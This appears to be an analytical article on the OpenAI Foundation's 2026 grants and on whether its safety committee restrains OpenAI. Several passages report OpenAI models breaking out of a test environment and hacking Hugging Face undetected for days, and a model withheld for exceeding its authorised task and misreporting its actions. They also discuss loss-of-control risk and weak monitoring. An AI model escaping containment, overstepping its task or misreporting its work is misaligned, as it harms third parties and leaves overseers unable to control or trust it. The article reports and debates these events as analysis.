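The Insider's *Фонд OpenAI выделит $250 млн на исследования об адаптации работников и экономик* reports that the foundation may run some of the jobs projects itself. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* records the first two of three parts of the community money: $40.5 million and then $9.5 million, which included grants to health groups such as Every Cure, a nonprofit that looks for new uses for existing drugs. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced another $50 million on 1 October. Recipients can use any company's AI tools or none.

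On these figures, the foundation has announced about $1.70 for cures for every dollar for resilience. This ratio is rough because the 2026 amounts in the table total only about $665 million of the $1 billion approved, and the rest could change it in either direction.

The resilience total is less than the $160 million that another safety funder, Coefficient Giving, gave to one new organisation, Resolution. If Zaremba divided the total equally among his four areas, model safety would get about $33 million, slightly less than Redwood Research received in a single grant.

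Some larger sums in the news came from the company, so they don't belong in this comparison. In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to a British government fund for alignment research, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. In September it promised $1 billion to help protect essential services from cyberattacks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) says the effort includes AI tools, training and technical help, so part of that sum may come as OpenAI's own products.

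### What resilience includes and leaves out

Zaremba's biosecurity plans resemble Buterin's list of protective technologies. The plans include early detection, air cleaning, protective equipment and medical treatments, with a preference for measures that work against any pathogen. Zaremba also wants to make it harder for attackers to get expertise and materials. In cybersecurity, he wants to help important organisations that can't afford to defend themselves.

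For model safety, he proposes independent evaluators, public infrastructure to check whether models are safe in use, and research on alignment. The fourth area is research on how AI affects children's development and relationships, which could lead to safety standards for products and advice for schools. This research is worthwhile but has little to do with catastrophic risk, so not all of the resilience money supports the safety agenda.

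None of the four areas covers slowing the development of AI or passing laws that would bind OpenAI. The foundation supports stronger industry standards, which are usually voluntary. It could legally pay for research on how governments should regulate AI companies, including research whose conclusions OpenAI would dislike. Such grants would be better evidence of the foundation's independence than grants for air filters, because they could cost the company money.

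### Adapting to AI or refusing to build it

Zaremba bases his case for resilience on the history of fire and electricity. Fires destroyed cities until people developed better materials, hydrants, fire departments and building codes. After Thomas Edison opened a power station in Manhattan in 1882, electricity killed workers and bystanders, and some cities debated giving it up. Insulation, circuit breakers, testing laboratories and common standards later made it safe enough for a child to use. Zaremba says OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment. He now regards alignment as critical but only one part of what society needs.

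The history supports him in one important way. No inventor could have made electricity safe alone, because safety also depended on builders, inspectors and users. But building and electrical codes worked partly because governments made them compulsory, and his programme includes no compulsory rules for AI companies.

The analogy also assumes that society can learn from accidents. A city that burns down can rebuild with better materials, but if an AI system permanently escaped human control, nobody could use the lesson to write a better safety code. Zaremba accepts that AI is developing much faster than earlier technologies did, and concludes that people must build the protections faster. One could equally conclude that companies should build AI more slowly.

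People who hold the rival view think some systems should not be released, or even built, until somebody knows how to control them. Neera Tanden, a former White House adviser, argued that technology should not be released if it can't be controlled, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. The Future of Life Institute has called for a temporary ban on building superintelligence. The difference between not releasing a system and not building it matters because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company uses it, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

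Christiano's position is between Zaremba's and the call for a ban. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he expects that people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without better alignment, and that most people could then die. He wants AI developers to strengthen their safeguards and slow down "as necessary", and thinks governments must also coordinate. He puts the risk of losing control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but warns that these are rough personal estimates.

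Those two numbers imply that the danger is growing. If the chance of getting through the first year safely is 96% and the chance of getting through all three is 85%, the yearly risk *r* in the second and third years satisfies:

0.96 × (1 − r)² = 0.85

This gives a risk of about 6% in each of those years. Anyone who believes these figures should prefer protections that will be ready within a year or two. A vaccine programme or a new field of research that takes a decade might arrive too late, even if it is otherwise excellent philanthropy. Slowing development would give the resilience programme more time to work, so the programme's supporters have their own reason to want a slowdown.

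### Whether the foundation will act against OpenAI

Critics say that a foundation won't restrain a company whose shares are nearly its only asset. If delaying a model lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, the foundation would lose about $1.4 billion on its equity, more than it planned to spend in its first year. But it has far more wealth than it can spend soon, and could lose half of it and still pay its full $25 billion commitment nearly three times over. The overlap between the boards is probably a greater obstacle to restraint, because most of the people who would have to stop a release are also responsible for the company's commercial success.

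OpenAI's conduct when speed and safety conflicted is the better test. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could come out on time, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a *New York Times* report carried by DT Next. In July the models broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI didn't notice for days.

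There is no public evidence that the Safety and Security Committee knew about the warning. Either it knew and failed to act effectively, or it didn't know and its power to stop releases was no help, since the attack happened during testing. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) concludes that voluntary risk management by companies can't replace enforceable law. The Delaware conditions are legally stronger than a voluntary promise, but they still let OpenAI's own nonprofit decide what is safe.

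OpenAI did slow down afterwards. In August it paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, as EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that the company moved resources towards safety. Altman presented the slowdown as the company's decision. The same month, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) described a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks, but OpenAI said the team still existed.

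The committee's clearest known decision was about the model Astra. In August, OpenAI said early findings suggested that Astra might reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks under the company's own safety framework. It released the model in early September. The committee has the final say on releases, according to Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*, so it must have approved this one or chosen not to stop it. New safeguards may have justified the decision, but the committee's reasons remain unknown, and Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents.

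On 28 September OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorised task and telling users what it had done (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, called the delay a good decision but questioned whether companies in a race could be trusted to judge the risk as the public would want (WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*, 2026).

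The delay did sacrifice speed for safety, but again it was the company that announced and explained it. OpenAI's November account of how it handles risk, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), says only that such decisions "may be" overseen by the foundation's committee, so readers can't tell whether the committee asked for the delay, approved it or learned of it afterwards.

In October, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, appealed directly to the committee in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking information to the press and said they had believed their contacts with outside safety groups were part of their jobs. They worried that the firings would make colleagues afraid to raise concerns. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside auditors access like an employee's, and to stop developments that would make models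 harder to monitor. This is only one side of a dispute about confidential information, but the committee had reason to investigate because a safety committee needs staff who will tell it about problems. The committee does not appear to have replied in public.

The disagreement widened on November 24, when Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their strongest internal models were unsafe to release. Some wanted training to stop, and others thought the problem could be fixed, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. An OpenAI spokesperson answered that new safety requirements could slow releases. The foundation and its committee do not appear to have responded publicly.

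This record doesn't prove that the committee is passive. Executives may drop a risky plan because they know the committee would reject it, and outsiders would see only the company's announcement. But the public record would look much the same if the committee never objected. One documented case of the committee stopping a release that executives wanted would be much stronger evidence of its influence than the delays so far.

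### Control as a means of safety

The foundation tells its critics that controlling OpenAI is its largest means of making AI safer. An outside funder can pay researchers to find a fault in a model but can't order the company to fix it. The foundation can replace the company's directors, and its committee can block the release of a dangerous model. Christiano gave a similar reason for joining, saying that OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion".

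The argument is good because one decision about a frontier model could easily matter more than the whole $130 million for resilience. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University who studies nonprofits, told Beaty that people tend to focus on the money but should also ask whether OpenAI's product serves humanity. By that standard, the grants are the less important part of the foundation's work, and generous spending on Alzheimer's can't make up for weak oversight of the company.

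Legal control may also be hard to use, as the staff revolt over Altman's dismissal showed in 2023. Under the 2025 rules, the committee can stop a model without removing anyone, a more limited power that staff might find easier to accept. The November reports suggest some employees would even welcome it.

Christiano says the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The foundation could meet that standard by publishing the committee's decisions on major models, including any disagreement with executives, after removing security details. It could also sell shares gradually and put the money into safety groups that don't depend on OpenAI's future value. Neither step would require it to give up control.
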